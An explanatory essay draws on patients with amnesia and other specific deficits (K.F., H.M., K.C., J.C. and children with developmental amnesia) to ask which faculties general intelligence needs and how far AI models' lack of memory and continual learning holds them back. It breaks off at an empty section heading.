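# What people who lack a mental faculty show about judging general intelligence in AI

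## What it means to ask which faculties general intelligence needs

For more than a century, neuropsychologists, who study how brain injury and unusual brain development affect the mind, have described people who lost one mental ability and kept most of the rest. Some can hold a sensible conversation but have no memory of it an hour later. Others reason well but cannot follow a spoken sentence. These cases are now relevant to the debate over whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems have general intelligence, meaning roughly the ability to handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. Much of that debate consists of listing abilities the systems lack, and some people lack the same abilities.

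In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, listed several gaps between current systems and artificial general intelligence (AI about as versatile as a human), including learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning (Fortune, 2026). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), faults language models because they stop learning once their training ends. "Their weights never change," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, referring to the numbers that training adjusts. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it keeps nothing from one session to the next.

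The question of which faculties general intelligence needs sounds odd when asked about a person. Adults with severe amnesia, most famously the patient known as H.M., remember almost nothing new, yet they often score normally on intelligence tests. But many of them cannot live alone.

Such verdicts can also become outdated. About two decades ago, Kak argued in *Artificial and Biological Intelligence* that computers had no inner representations and so could never match animals, even the pigeons that psychologists had trained to pick out photographs with trees in them. Ordinary phone software can now pick out such photographs.

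People who agree that AI has a gap can still disagree about how much it matters. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 called the lack of continual learning (learning that goes on after training) a "huge huge problem", while Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thought it "not as difficult as it seems". Patel still holds, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that the missing learning abilities make models less productive, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Studying people who lack a mental faculty might help show whether a gap will hold a system back.

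### Faculties, IQ and why test scores go together

A faculty is a broad mental ability that psychologists can test separately from others. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists ten. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and steering one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, inhibition, flexibility). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The paper's hypothesis is that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. Someone could accept this and still deny that general intelligence requires all ten faculties, because those tasks might be few or unimportant.

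IQ is an older and cruder measure. A psychologist gives a person about ten short tests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and copying patterns with blocks, then adds up the results and compares the total with those of other people the same age. The average is set at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. An IQ is therefore a rank among people, and a score of 113 is higher than about four in five of them. Fluid intelligence is the narrower ability to solve new problems that do not depend on learned knowledge. It is usually tested with matrices, which are grids of abstract shapes with one piece missing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes something close to it under the name "on-the-spot reasoning".

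People who score well on one of these tests tend to score well on the others. A person with a large vocabulary, for example, usually scores above average on arithmetic and matrices too. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman attributed this to a single general factor, *g*, which contributes to every test. If *g* has a weight of 0.8 in one test and 0.7 in another, and nothing else links the two, their scores will correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

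Scores on different mental tests can correlate even if the mind has no general factor. Suppose the mind consists of 100 small independent processes, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Factor analysis, the statistical method that reduces a table of correlations to a few underlying dimensions, would find a general factor here too. Hendrycks and colleagues base their list of ten abilities on a century of factor analyses, and they point out that real tasks mix abilities. For example, following a film takes hearing, sight and working memory (the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once).

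So the correlations cannot show which faculties depend on which. They come mostly from healthy people, in whom every faculty works to some degree, and they are compatible with the loss of one faculty impairing the rest or hardly affecting them. They may not apply to machines either. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that performance on IQ puzzles at best correlates with wider competence in humans, so a language model's high score on them proves little about its competence elsewhere. By the same reasoning, they hold that a strange mistake does not disprove general intelligence in a system that handles many goals in many environments.

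### How one patient can be evidence

One person who can learn a list of words but cannot hold a few words in mind would refute the claim that learning a list requires holding words in mind. A survey of ten thousand healthy people would not refute it, since nearly all of them can do both. Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when one ability is impaired while another stays normal.

In a single dissociation, a patient fails one task but can still do another. The spared task may just be easier, so that a general loss of mental capacity impaired the harder one first. A second patient with the reverse pattern completes a double dissociation and rules out this explanation. If the tasks differed only in how much of one common capacity they needed, no loss of that capacity could impair the easier task and spare the harder one.

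The classic example concerns memory. In the late 1960s, the leading theory, by Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin, held that information passes through a short-term store on its way to long-term memory, and that people use the same store to reason and decide. If so, a person with a damaged short-term store should learn and think poorly.

*The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) describes a man, K.F., who should have been such a person. He had fractured the left side of his skull in a motorcycle accident at 17 and was 28 when the paper described him. Healthy adults can repeat back about seven spoken digits, but K.F. could reliably repeat only one. He got 12 of 20 two-digit strings right and 1 of 20 four-digit strings. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice then tested other explanations for the failure. They ruled out poor hearing because,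 when they read out a list at one number per second and asked him to tap at a particular number, he caught it 20 times out of 20. They also ruled out trouble with speaking, because he did little better when he pointed to the digits on a card instead of saying them.

His long-term learning was normal. On a standard test of learning word pairs, he scored 14.5, less than half a standard deviation below the average of 15.72 for healthy people in their twenties. He learned a list of ten spoken words in seven attempts, while healthy people took nine on average, and two months later he could still recall seven of them.

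Amnesic patients can have normal short-term memory but great difficulty learning new material. In *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* (2021), Alan Baddeley recalls Warrington telling him that such patients forgot everything the moment they were interrupted. When the two tested one patient, they found that she lost briefly held material at the ordinary rate. According to the review *Fractionation of human memory*, amnesic patients have a normal digit span and recall the last few items of a list as well as other people do, but recall earlier items very poorly. Corsi's thesis at McGill University cites a study in which patients with damage to the inner parts of both temporal lobes had normal immediate memory but could not learn a series of digits longer than their span.

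Together, these patients make it very hard to hold that short-term and long-term memory are one system, and K.F.'s case alone is evidence against the idea that everything learned must pass through a working verbal store. Baddeley and Graham Hitch could not get access to patients like K.F., so they simulated the deficit in students by having them repeat strings of up to eight digits while solving reasoning problems. With the longest strings, the students were about 50% slower, but their error rate stayed at around 5%. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that "short-term memory" had been a label for several things, among them a store for speech sounds, which K.F. had largely lost, and a system for controlling attention, which he had apparently kept. Anyone who scores an AI system on "memory" likewise risks treating several things as one.

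### Three senses of "need"

K.F. could learn word lists without a functioning verbal short-term memory, so he did not need it for that task. He might still have needed it to learn to talk. A faculty may be needed to acquire a skill, to keep using it, or only when nothing else can take its place.

Baddeley's patient P.V., an Italian woman who had had a stroke, shows the difference between acquiring a language and using one. Her verbal span was badly reduced, but she understood words and short sentences perfectly well and learned pairs of Italian words at a normal rate. Baddeley and two Italian colleagues asked her to learn eight Russian words. By the time every healthy volunteer had learned all eight, P.V. had not learned any. She did not need the short-term verbal store to keep using a language she knew, but she needed it, or something else she had lost, to start learning a new one.

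Evidence from children supports the same conclusion. Baddeley and Susan Gathercole studied eight-year-olds who had the language of six-year-olds but normal nonverbal ability, and found them especially poor at repeating long made-up words. In healthy children, skill at repeating such words predicted vocabulary a year later, and early on vocabulary did not seem to influence repetition skill. This evidence is weaker than P.V.'s because it rests on correlations, but she was a single case, and Baddeley had no second patient to compare with her.

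Sometimes a person needs a faculty while using a skill, however well they learned the skill beforehand. K.F. had 17 years of practice at repeating what people said to him, but after the accident he could not repeat a short sentence.

Even that failure depended on how the digits were presented. When the testers read out pairs of digits at two digits per second, K.F. repeated 8 of 30 pairs. At one digit every two seconds, he repeated 29. He also did much better with printed digits than with spoken ones. The researchers suspected that the slower pace let his intact long-term memory take over. Reaching a result by another route like this is called compensation, and much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it should count. Language models that keep nothing between sessions can use stored notes, or software that searches a database and adds the results to their input. Hendrycks and colleagues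 regard such devices as workarounds that hide a missing memory. Burnell and colleagues would score the whole system, including built-in tools, though they admit this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Their rule seems better for predicting what a system can do, just as we would let an amnesic man use his diary when judging how well he manages his week. But to predict where the system will fail, we also need to know that it relies on these tools.

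A person's age at injury affects what their case can show about which faculties intelligence needs. K.F. was injured at 17 and P.V. as an adult, so both had learned to speak, read and reason with their faculties intact. Their cases can show what a mature mind can do without, but not whether a mind could have developed without it. Only people injured at birth or in early childhood provide evidence about that. A language model whose weights are frozen after training resembles, in this one respect, an adult who stopped learning after leaving school, while a system built from the start without some faculty is closer to the injured child. But people injured early may also recover better, because young brains reorganise more. Children who suffer damage to the left hemisphere often go on to speak nearly normally, whereas the same damage would leave an adult with lasting trouble speaking or understanding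 language.

### Limits of the method

Brain injuries rarely follow the boundaries between faculties that psychologists care about. When Warrington first invited Baddeley to study amnesic patients, he doubted that their damage would be in theoretically interesting places. The patient K.F. had been unconscious for ten weeks and later developed epilepsy. His IQ was 113 on the nonverbal tests but 79 on the verbal ones, which is lower than about nine people in ten score. He spoke haltingly, read slightly below the level of a nine-year-old and spelled like a six-year-old. Baddeley's account, written half a century later, describes patients of K.F.'s type as having apparently normal language. The 1969 record is less tidy than that, and retelling a case can easily make it seem purer than it was.

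The way patients are selected for study is a bigger worry. Baddeley notes that patients who lose only verbal span are rare, while patients who lose it along with other language abilities are common. Researchers look for the pure cases, and journals have little reason to publish a case in which many abilities are slightly impaired.

Chance can also help produce a striking case. If ten tests all correlate at 0.5, the gap between a person's standardised scores on any two of them has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.5) = 1, so about 4.6% of healthy people will show a gap of two standard deviations or more in one direction or the other. Ten tests make 45 pairs, so the average healthy person will show about two such gaps (45 × 0.046). A researcher who runs many tests on many patients and writes up the most lopsided profile can find a dissociation where there is none. This objection doesn't apply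 to K.F.'s span, because hardly any healthy adult repeats fewer than four digits, but it does apply to subtler cases.

Patients who do well without a faculty are stronger evidence about whether it is necessary than patients who do badly. Their success shows that an adult human mind can do without the faculty, whereas failure may come from other damage caused by the same injury. Patients described as lacking a faculty also usually retain a little of it. K.F. had a short-term memory span of one item, and nobody knows how much that remaining capacity helped him.

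### Bostrom's argument from specific deficits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used such people to make a different argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability. He wrote that some people with autism have striking difficulty with social understanding but function well in other areas, and that people with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune but are otherwise mostly normal. He argued that if every mental talent required only enough general processing power or general intelligence, these people would have the missing talents too, so those talents must also require specialised circuitry. He added that there may be talents no human has, because no human brain contains the circuitry for them, and that a machine with such talents could gain enormously. He compared this to the gain from language, without which *Homo sapiens* might have been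 just another ape.

This dissociation argument is sound for the missing talents, but it shows that general ability is not enough for them, which is the reverse of asking whether general ability needs them. People with amusia provide evidence on both questions, since their general ability neither gives them music nor depends on it. The comparison with language is about whether a whole species acquires it. Apes that never had language would not have built a civilisation, but it does not follow that an adult who loses language stops thinking.

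It is unclear what "specialised circuitry" amounts to. A person who cannot recognise tunes may have trouble hearing small differences in pitch, in which case the specialised part is not for music. Warrington and Shallice tested K.F.'s hearing to rule out this kind of explanation. Specialised circuitry also need not be inborn. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have shaped a part of the brain for reading, but a stroke can take away a person's ability to read and leave speech and even writing intact. Practice must have built that circuitry out of something more general, and a machine that learned well enough might build its own.

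## Adults who can no longer form new memories

In 1953, the neurosurgeon William Scoville operated on H.M., a 27-year-old American factory worker whose severe epilepsy had left him unable to work. Scoville removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Few people suspected at the time that the brain needs the hippocampus to store new memories. H.M.'s convulsions became rare, but he could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. He had anterograde amnesia, the inability to form lasting new memories after an injury, until he died in 2008.

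*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) gives examples from the daily life of the patient H.M. He would use the lawn mower and have to ask his mother the next day where it was. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting any better at them. Half an hour after eating lunch with Brenda Milner, the psychologist who tested him, he could not name anything he had eaten or remember having lunch at all. Yet he seemed fairly normal to a casual observer, because he understood and reasoned as well as before.

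His test scores show the same gap. The memory quotient in the table comes from a separate set of tests and, like IQ, has an average of 100.

| When tested | IQ | Memory quotient |
|---|---|---|
| 1953, shortly before the operation | 104 | not reported |
| 1955 | 112 | 67 |
| 1962 | 118 | 64 |
| Age 44 | 116 | not reported |
| Age 71–72 | 112 | not reported |

The 1962 scores come from *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968), and the last two scores come from *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*. Milner and her colleagues attributed the rise in H.M.'s scores after the operation to his having fewer seizures. Before surgery, he had as many as 12 small seizures in a two-hour testing session.

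H.M.'s normal IQ scores are good evidence that people can reason with what they already know without storing anything new. But the tests hardly measured the ability he had lost. Each question stands alone, so nobody has to remember the fifth one to answer the twentieth, and H.M. had learned his vocabulary and general knowledge before 1953.

Scoville had performed similar operations on psychiatric patients, and Milner tested several of them too. Three had almost the same IQ (122, 122 and 123) but very different memory quotients (70, 125 and 81). Of the three, only the patient with a memory quotient of 125 had a hippocampus that Scoville had left alone. The patient with 70, D.C., was a doctor who could describe his medical training in minute detail. He told Milner that he had arrived at the hospital the night before, though he had been there for six weeks. At her request he drew a dog and an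 elephant, and half an hour later he did not recognise the drawings as his own. Most of these patients had been too disturbed for proper testing before surgery, so nobody can say whether their IQs had been higher before it.

### Reasoning from moment to moment

H.M. could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, which is a little low for someone of his intelligence but better than before his operation. K.F. had roughly the reverse pattern of abilities, since he could repeat only one digit but learned word lists normally. H.M. could retain information for much longer than a few seconds if nobody interrupted him. *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) reports that he once kept a three-digit number in mind for 15 minutes by rehearsing it with an elaborate scheme. He forgot the whole episode when his attention moved to something else. P.B., a civil engineer with amnesia,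 could repeat nine digits and do complicated mental arithmetic quickly and accurately.

H.M. also did well on a test of flexible thinking, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, and works out which rule applies from the examiner's "right" or "wrong". After ten correct cards in a row, the examiner changes the rule without saying so. In 1962 H.M. completed all six stages in 84 cards and made unusually few errors from sticking to an old rule. Milner and colleagues thought his amnesia probably helped, since he quickly forgot a rule once it stopped working. Afterwards, he believed he had sorted by the same rule throughout.

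Researchers compared H.M. with K.M., who had lost the front part of both frontal lobes to surgery. K.M. kept sorting by old rules, but when he had to pick out 12 faces from a set of 25 after a 90-second delay, he made only one mistake. H.M. did badly on the face test. The two men show a double dissociation, since each did well on the task the other found hard.

H.M. could not remember recent events, but he often worked out what must have happened. Shown a Kennedy half-dollar in 1968, he recognised the president and knew that Kennedy had been assassinated. He could not name the successor, but said, "It must have been the vice-president, because that's the law." On a trip to Boston in 1966, while his mother was in hospital, the researchers asked who had packed his bag. He thought it was his mother, then added that if something was wrong with her, it could have been his father. He was right,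 and had reasoned soundly from a vague worry whose cause he had forgotten. By the next day the worry was gone too. He reasoned as well as before, but without the information he needed, he said it must have been his mother, because she always did these things.

### Learning slowly

H.M. could still learn new skills. Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the star only in a mirror, which is awkward at first. He became good at it within ten attempts and kept the skill over three days, although at the end he did not remember having done the task before. Later researchers found the same for other skills, such as reading mirror-reversed words. Squire regards Milner's finding as the first hint that the brain has more than one kind of memory. Psychologists now use the term "declarative memory" for memory of facts and events, which people can consciously recall.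 Skills and habits belong to a separate group, which amnesia largely spares.

Facts and routes were much harder for him. In one task he had to find and remember a path with 28 turning points across a board of metal bolts. Healthy people learn it in fewer than 25 attempts, but H.M. showed no improvement in 215. Milner and her colleagues shortened the path to eight turning points, but he still did not improve in 125 attempts. When they shortened it again, so that he could easily hold it all in mind at once, he learned it after 155 attempts. Six days later he relearned it much faster than the first time.

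He did better on a test of recognising objects from incomplete drawings. On the first try he made 21 errors, compared with an average of 25.5 for healthy men of his age. An hour later he took the test again, without remembering the first try, and made 11 errors. The healthy men cut their average to 3.6, but they could remember the names of the objects and try them out.

Surprisingly, H.M. learned the layout of a bungalow his family moved to in 1958, five years after his operation. He drew an accurate floor plan of it from memory in 1966 and drew it again in 1977, three years after moving out. He had walked through its rooms thousands of times, and he probably never lost the ability to learn constant features of his surroundings through long repetition. But he could no longer learn a fact by encountering it once or a few times, which is how people learn most of what they need to know on a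 given day.

### Life and work after the operation

H.M.'s mother looked after him and usually went everywhere with him. He kept himself neat but needed reminding to shave. After his father died in 1967, he spent weekdays at a state rehabilitation centre, where staff gave him work designed for people with severe intellectual disabilities, such as mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard frames for display. After six months, he could not describe the place, the job or the route there. Fourteen years after the operation, Milner and colleagues judged him totally incapable of looking after himself, although he had an above-average IQ.

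His memory loss may not explain all of this, because he had other problems. Epilepsy had stopped him from working before 1953, and he continued to have small attacks. Scoville had also removed most of his amygdala, a nearby structure involved in emotion, and afterwards H.M. rarely mentioned being hungry and did not report pain. Milner and her colleagues were surely right to argue that changes in drive could not explain his forgetfulness, but those changes might explain part of his dependence. He had also always lived with parents who did things for him, so he never had to find out how much he could manage alone.

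### Facts without events

The Canadian patient K.C. suffered widespread brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981, and Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues reviewed two decades of research on him in 2005. Like H.M., K.C. could not form lasting memories of new events. But he also could not recall a single event from his life before the accident, whereas H.M. in the early years after surgery could tell stories about school and his first jobs. K.C. had lost his episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own past. He kept his semantic memory, the knowledge of facts and meanings, including facts about himself, which he knew in much the way he might have known them about someone else.

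K.C.'s scores on intelligence tests stayed within the normal range, and he could hold a conversation and play card games. In an interview with New Hampshire Public Radio (2014), Rosenbaum said that patients like K.C. can use their spared knowledge of the world and of themselves to make up for what they have lost. K.C.'s brain damage was much less confined to one area than H.M.'s, so his case is weaker evidence about which part of the brain does what. But it is strong evidence that someone can know who he is, and know a great deal about the world, without remembering how he learned any of it.

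### Imagining and inventing

Amnesic patients may have trouble imagining their future as well as remembering their past. When asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, H.M. replied, "whatever is beneficial." K.C. could not describe his own future, according to the review *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*. But no one formally tested H.M. on this, and K.C.'s brain damage was so widespread that his difficulty could have had many causes.

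Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) ran a more careful test, reported in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*. The first author, Demis Hassabis, now runs Google DeepMind. They asked five amnesic patients with damage mainly to the hippocampus on both sides, and ten matched healthy people, to imagine scenes from short descriptions, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a beautiful tropical bay. The healthy people described the scenes in detail. The patients produced fragments that did not fit together in space, according to HealthDay's *Amnesiacs Have Difficulty Imagining New Experiences*. The researchers suggested that the hippocampus provides the spatial setting that holds the parts of an imagined experience together. If they were right, remembering and imagining depend on some of the same machinery, and a person who loses one will tend to lose the other.

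A person can have disabling amnesia and still imagine scenes normally, so the link is looser than the paper's title implies. One of the five patients, P01, had dense amnesia and had lost half the volume of both hippocampi, but imagined scenes normally. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) reports the same result in another man with a similar loss, who had been amnesic since childhood. Both men kept some ability to recognise things they had seen before, and their remaining hippocampal tissue was active during brain scans. That tissue may be enough for imagining scenes.

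Patients with amnesia can also still think about how things might have gone differently. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014), patients took complex events apart and worked out plausible alternatives about as well as matched healthy people. The one subtle difference was that patients tended to avoid alternatives that required imagining a spatial scene. So the part of imagination that amnesia threatens seems to be building scenes, and patients can reason about alternatives without it.

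The evidence on creativity points the other way. Melissa Duff and colleagues (2013) gave patients with hippocampal damage the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which ask people to come up with many original ideas, such as unusual uses for an ordinary object, and to turn simple shapes into pictures. The patients scored significantly lower than matched healthy people on both the verbal and the drawing parts. The review *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* explains such results by saying that creative thinking requires quickly combining existing memories in new ways, which the hippocampus does.

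There may be a simpler explanation. Listing ideas for several minutes is partly a memory task, because people have to keep track of which ideas they have already given and which direction they were exploring. A patient who forgets this will repeat himself or start again. If this explanation is right, a written list of the ideas so far would help the patient, but not someone whose ability to combine ideas was damaged.

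### How J.C. managed

J.C. is the best example of what notes can do. He was a law student at Cambridge when a brain haemorrhage left him with severe amnesia at about the age of 20. Over several years he built up a system of aids, which he described in a 1997 paper, *Coping with Amnesia*, written with the neuropsychologist Barbara Wilson and a colleague, Hughes. A watch alarm prompted him at intervals to record what he was doing. He carried a dictaphone and a personal organiser, and used his recordings to write a journal. His memory did not recover, but he came to live alone and support himself through self-employed craft work.

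J.C.'s life looks like the opposite of H.M.'s, though both men had severe amnesia and good general intelligence, so intelligence alone cannot explain the difference. Writing notes is easier than using them, because a person has to remember that the notes exist and look at them at the right time, which an amnesic person tends to forget. J.C.'s alarm partly solved this problem by prompting him. Checking the organiser could also become a habit, since H.M.'s mirror drawing shows that amnesic people can acquire new routines even when they don't remember practising them.

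J.C. was also young, had already learned how to study and organise himself, and knew that he had a memory problem. He changed his system as he discovered what worked, which takes planning and the ability to notice one's own failures. A patient with damage to the frontal lobes as well as to memory would have found this much harder. H.M. had these abilities in the laboratory, judging by his card sorting. He may have lacked the opportunity to develop a system like J.C.'s, since his family ran his life for him, or his amnesia may have been more severe, but two cases are too few to tell.

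Wilson wrote about J.C. because he had done unusually well, so his case does not show how many amnesic patients could do the same. But one case is enough to show that a person can run his own life without being able to form new memories.

Baddeley and Wilson (2002) found a few amnesic patients who could repeat a short story straight away about as well as healthy people could, although they recalled almost none of it after a delay. A story contains far more words than anyone can hold in a verbal short-term store. These patients had well-preserved intelligence and executive functions, and Baddeley and Wilson suggested that such patients use their general knowledge and attention to bind the story into a temporary whole, in what Baddeley calls the episodic buffer. A patient who can do this can follow a long explanation or a conversation while it lasts.

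High intelligence does not guarantee good immediate recall, though. H.M. and D.C., with IQs of 112 and 122, both did poorly when Milner asked them to repeat stories immediately after hearing them. On Baddeley and Wilson's account, some executive weakness would have to explain this, but H.M.'s card sorting shows no sign of one.

### Do language models have anterograde amnesia?

People often say that language models have anterograde amnesia. Transformer compares them with Leonard, the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The comparison is useful, but a language model has at least four things that might count as memory, and each differs from its human counterpart in a different way.

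The trained weights hold what a model learned before its release. They resemble the knowledge H.M. had acquired by 1953, since conversations do not change them. But H.M. remembered scenes from his childhood, while a model knows facts without any record of the occasions on which it learned them, which makes it more like K.C.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Seth Herd, a researcher with a background in cognitive neuroscience, compares it to human working memory but notes that the context window can be much larger. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old Google model, could take in about 2 million tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 25 novels. H.M. could hold six digits, and he forgot the previous task as soon as he started a new one. A model can return to the first page of a long conversation after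 dozens of changes of subject. So a model is not amnesic within a session, though "amnesia" may be the right word for what happens when the session ends.

Developers can also let a model keep notes or search a database of past conversations. Herd compares this to episodic memory, partly because such a system can bring back an old conversation when something in a new one resembles it. Others would compare it to J.C.'s organiser, since the model reads text that it stored earlier. When ChatGPT improved its memory of users in April 2025, people who probed it concluded that it was retrieving past chats and writing summaries of the user, without any change to the model's weights. These systems have an advantage over J.C. because they can store everything word for word without effort. But J.C. needed more than stored notes, and these systems do too, since they often fail to find the most relevant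 item.

Finally, developers can change the weights through further training, which Herd compares with the way people acquire facts and skills. Further training tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new material overwrites what the network already knew. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Companies limit it by mixing old material in with the new, or by adding a small set of trainable weights and leaving the original ones frozen. H.M. learned the layout of his bungalow by living in it, but a model learns nothing by being used. Its developers have to select data and run the training. Replacing a model with a newer version doesn't cure this amnesia, because the new version is a different, though related, model with more recent knowledge.

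The comparison between people with amnesia and AI models is weakest for skills. H.M. got better at mirror drawing with practice, even though he did not remember practising. A model whose weights are frozen can keep notes on its practice. If it writes down that an approach failed, it can avoid that approach next time, which may help a great deal. But it has to read the note every time, and repetition cannot give it a skill it no longer needs to think about, as it did for H.M.

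Language models also don't have the problems with imagination that Hassabis found in amnesic patients. A model can fluently describe a tropical beach with a sensible layout. In the human brain, the hippocampus may both store events and build scenes, so damage to it can impair both abilities. Nothing ties these abilities together in software. What amnesic people cannot do is therefore a poor guide to what a model without long-term memory cannot do.

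### Can someone who cannot learn hold a job?

Herd uses amnesia to argue that AI companies will have strong reasons to give their systems memory. He imagines a person with plenty of knowledge and skill who can't learn anything new. Such a person could do simple office tasks by following instructions. But almost every task has subtleties, and even data entry goes better when workers learn to recognise common errors. An ordinary employee picks these up with a little guidance, such as a warning that two fields are easily reversed. The employer of a person with amnesia would have to write ever longer instructions instead, which Herd expects to be maddening. He concludes that people with dense amnesia are "not highly employable for knowledge work", and that AI agents that can learn on the job will have a large economic advantage over those that can't.

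H.M.'s work with the cigarette lighters seems to confirm this, but epilepsy had put him out of work before he became amnesic. D.C. had severe schizophrenia and K.C. had widespread brain damage, so none of these three cases is a clean test of whether amnesia alone makes a person unemployable. Herd notes that pure cases are very rare and that two patients accounted for most of the literature when he studied it.

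J.C. is a better test, and his case supports part of the argument. He earned his own living, so a person with dense amnesia can hold down work. But his work was a craft, where a worker can see from the materials how far the job has got and learns the skill by hand. He did not become a lawyer, a job that requires recalling what a client said last month and why a colleague rejected an argument, much of which never gets written down. Herd's claim was about knowledge work, and J.C.'s case gives no reason to reject it for humans.

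Whether it carries over to AI depends on the job. An employer won't mind writing long instructions if they only have to write them once and a thousand copies of the worker can read them in seconds. Software work is also unusual because nearly everything a programmer needs to know about the state of a project is in the files, and running the tests shows whether a change has broken something. The codebase serves the same purpose as J.C.'s notes. This may be why, as Transformer puts it, language models "have taken over software engineering" without being able to learn in the strict sense. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks models would have a transformational impact even if they never got continual learning.

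Herd anticipated some of this. The evaluation group METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted as the time a human would need. Herd suggested that these tasks may in effect have been selected for not needing much memory. If so, progress on them would be weak evidence that an agent could do a job that lasts for months and depends on what happened in the second week. An employer thinking about replacing a worker with an agent would do better to ask how much of the job is written down than how long each task takes.

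### Measuring whether AI can keep learning

Whether a model has a memory depends on whether the tester counts notes and searches. Hendrycks and colleagues did not count them, and in 2025 they gave GPT-5 a score of 0% for storing new memories. A tester who does count them would have to measure how well the whole system works over weeks of use. In spring 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning, although the techniques existed. He thought the obstacle was that agents were not yet competent enough to decide what was worth remembering, as J.C. had to do every time his alarm went off.

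Some researchers are trying to change the models themselves. The brain seems to solve the problem of forgetting by dividing the work between two systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly from repetition. H.M. had lost most of the fast system but kept the slow one, which fits his taking years to learn a floor plan. Two designs from Google Research borrow this division. Titans, first published in December 2024, adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, gives a model layers that change at different speeds, so the fast ones can take in new information while the slow ones protect the old.

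A model built in the second way, called HOPE, beat standard language models on several benchmarks. It had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, while the largest commercial models were thought to have around a trillion. The roboticist Chris Paxton said it seemed far from useful on anything but toy tasks. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such models were "probably just" forgetting a little less. The benchmarks measured how well HOPE retained old knowledge, not whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings.

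Liu's own standard is much higher. He wants a system that gathers its own training data from its experience, works out what problem it is trying to solve, and learns new information without losing the old. Most healthy adults meet this standard without noticing. H.M. could not meet it, and J.C. needed a watch, a dictaphone and an hour of writing to do so.

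## Children who grew up with damaged episodic memory

H.M. had been learning words and facts for 27 years when he became amnesic, so his case doesn't show whether a child with similar damage could learn them. Doctors used to expect such a child to grow up with a severe intellectual disability, but nobody had yet described one injured before the age of nine.

In *Differential Effects of Early Hippocampal Pathology on Episodic and Semantic Memory* (1997), the neuropsychologist Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and a team at London's Institute of Child Health described three young people whose hippocampi had both been damaged early in life by lack of oxygen. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Disabled Children Open Door To Memory, Learning*, Beth had no heartbeat for about eight minutes at birth, Kate stopped breathing at age 9, and Jon was injured either during a premature birth or by convulsions at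 age 4. At the time of the study, Beth was 14, Kate was 22 and Jon was 19. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020), a review that disputes part of the London team's interpretation, reports that their hippocampi had 43% to 61% of the normal volume.

All three forgot things constantly, including conversations they had just had, and got lost on the way to class. Their parents rated how often they forgot 29 kinds of everyday event, and the vast majority of the ratings fell between "more than once a week" and "more than once a day". In the laboratory, each tried to learn which of 20 faces went with which voice, and which of 20 objects went with which place on a screen. Each task had up to ten rounds of 20 questions with two possible answers, so guessing throughout would produce about 100 errors.

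| | Age at injury | Face–voice errors | Object–place errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth | birth | 57 | 86 |
| Jon | by 4 | 20 | 75 |
| Kate | 9 | 31 | 95 |
| Healthy average | none | 5.8 | 4.2 |

Yet all three went to mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were low average to average. Beth's intellectual development was the weakest, but her scans also showed a marked loss of white matter outside the hippocampus, which could be the reason. Jon had no visible damage outside the hippocampus. Maguire and colleagues report that at 28 he had an IQ of 114 and read normally.

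Doctors now call this condition developmental amnesia. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) describes 18 patients with an average IQ of 95 and an average memory quotient of 61, compared with 108 for matched healthy people. Their literacy and numeracy were normal, and they scored very well on vocabulary. These averages show that Jon was not an isolated case, but they don't show what early hippocampal damage usually does to a child, because a child whose oxygen loss caused wider damage and a low IQ would probably get a different diagnosis.

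### Why the finding was surprising

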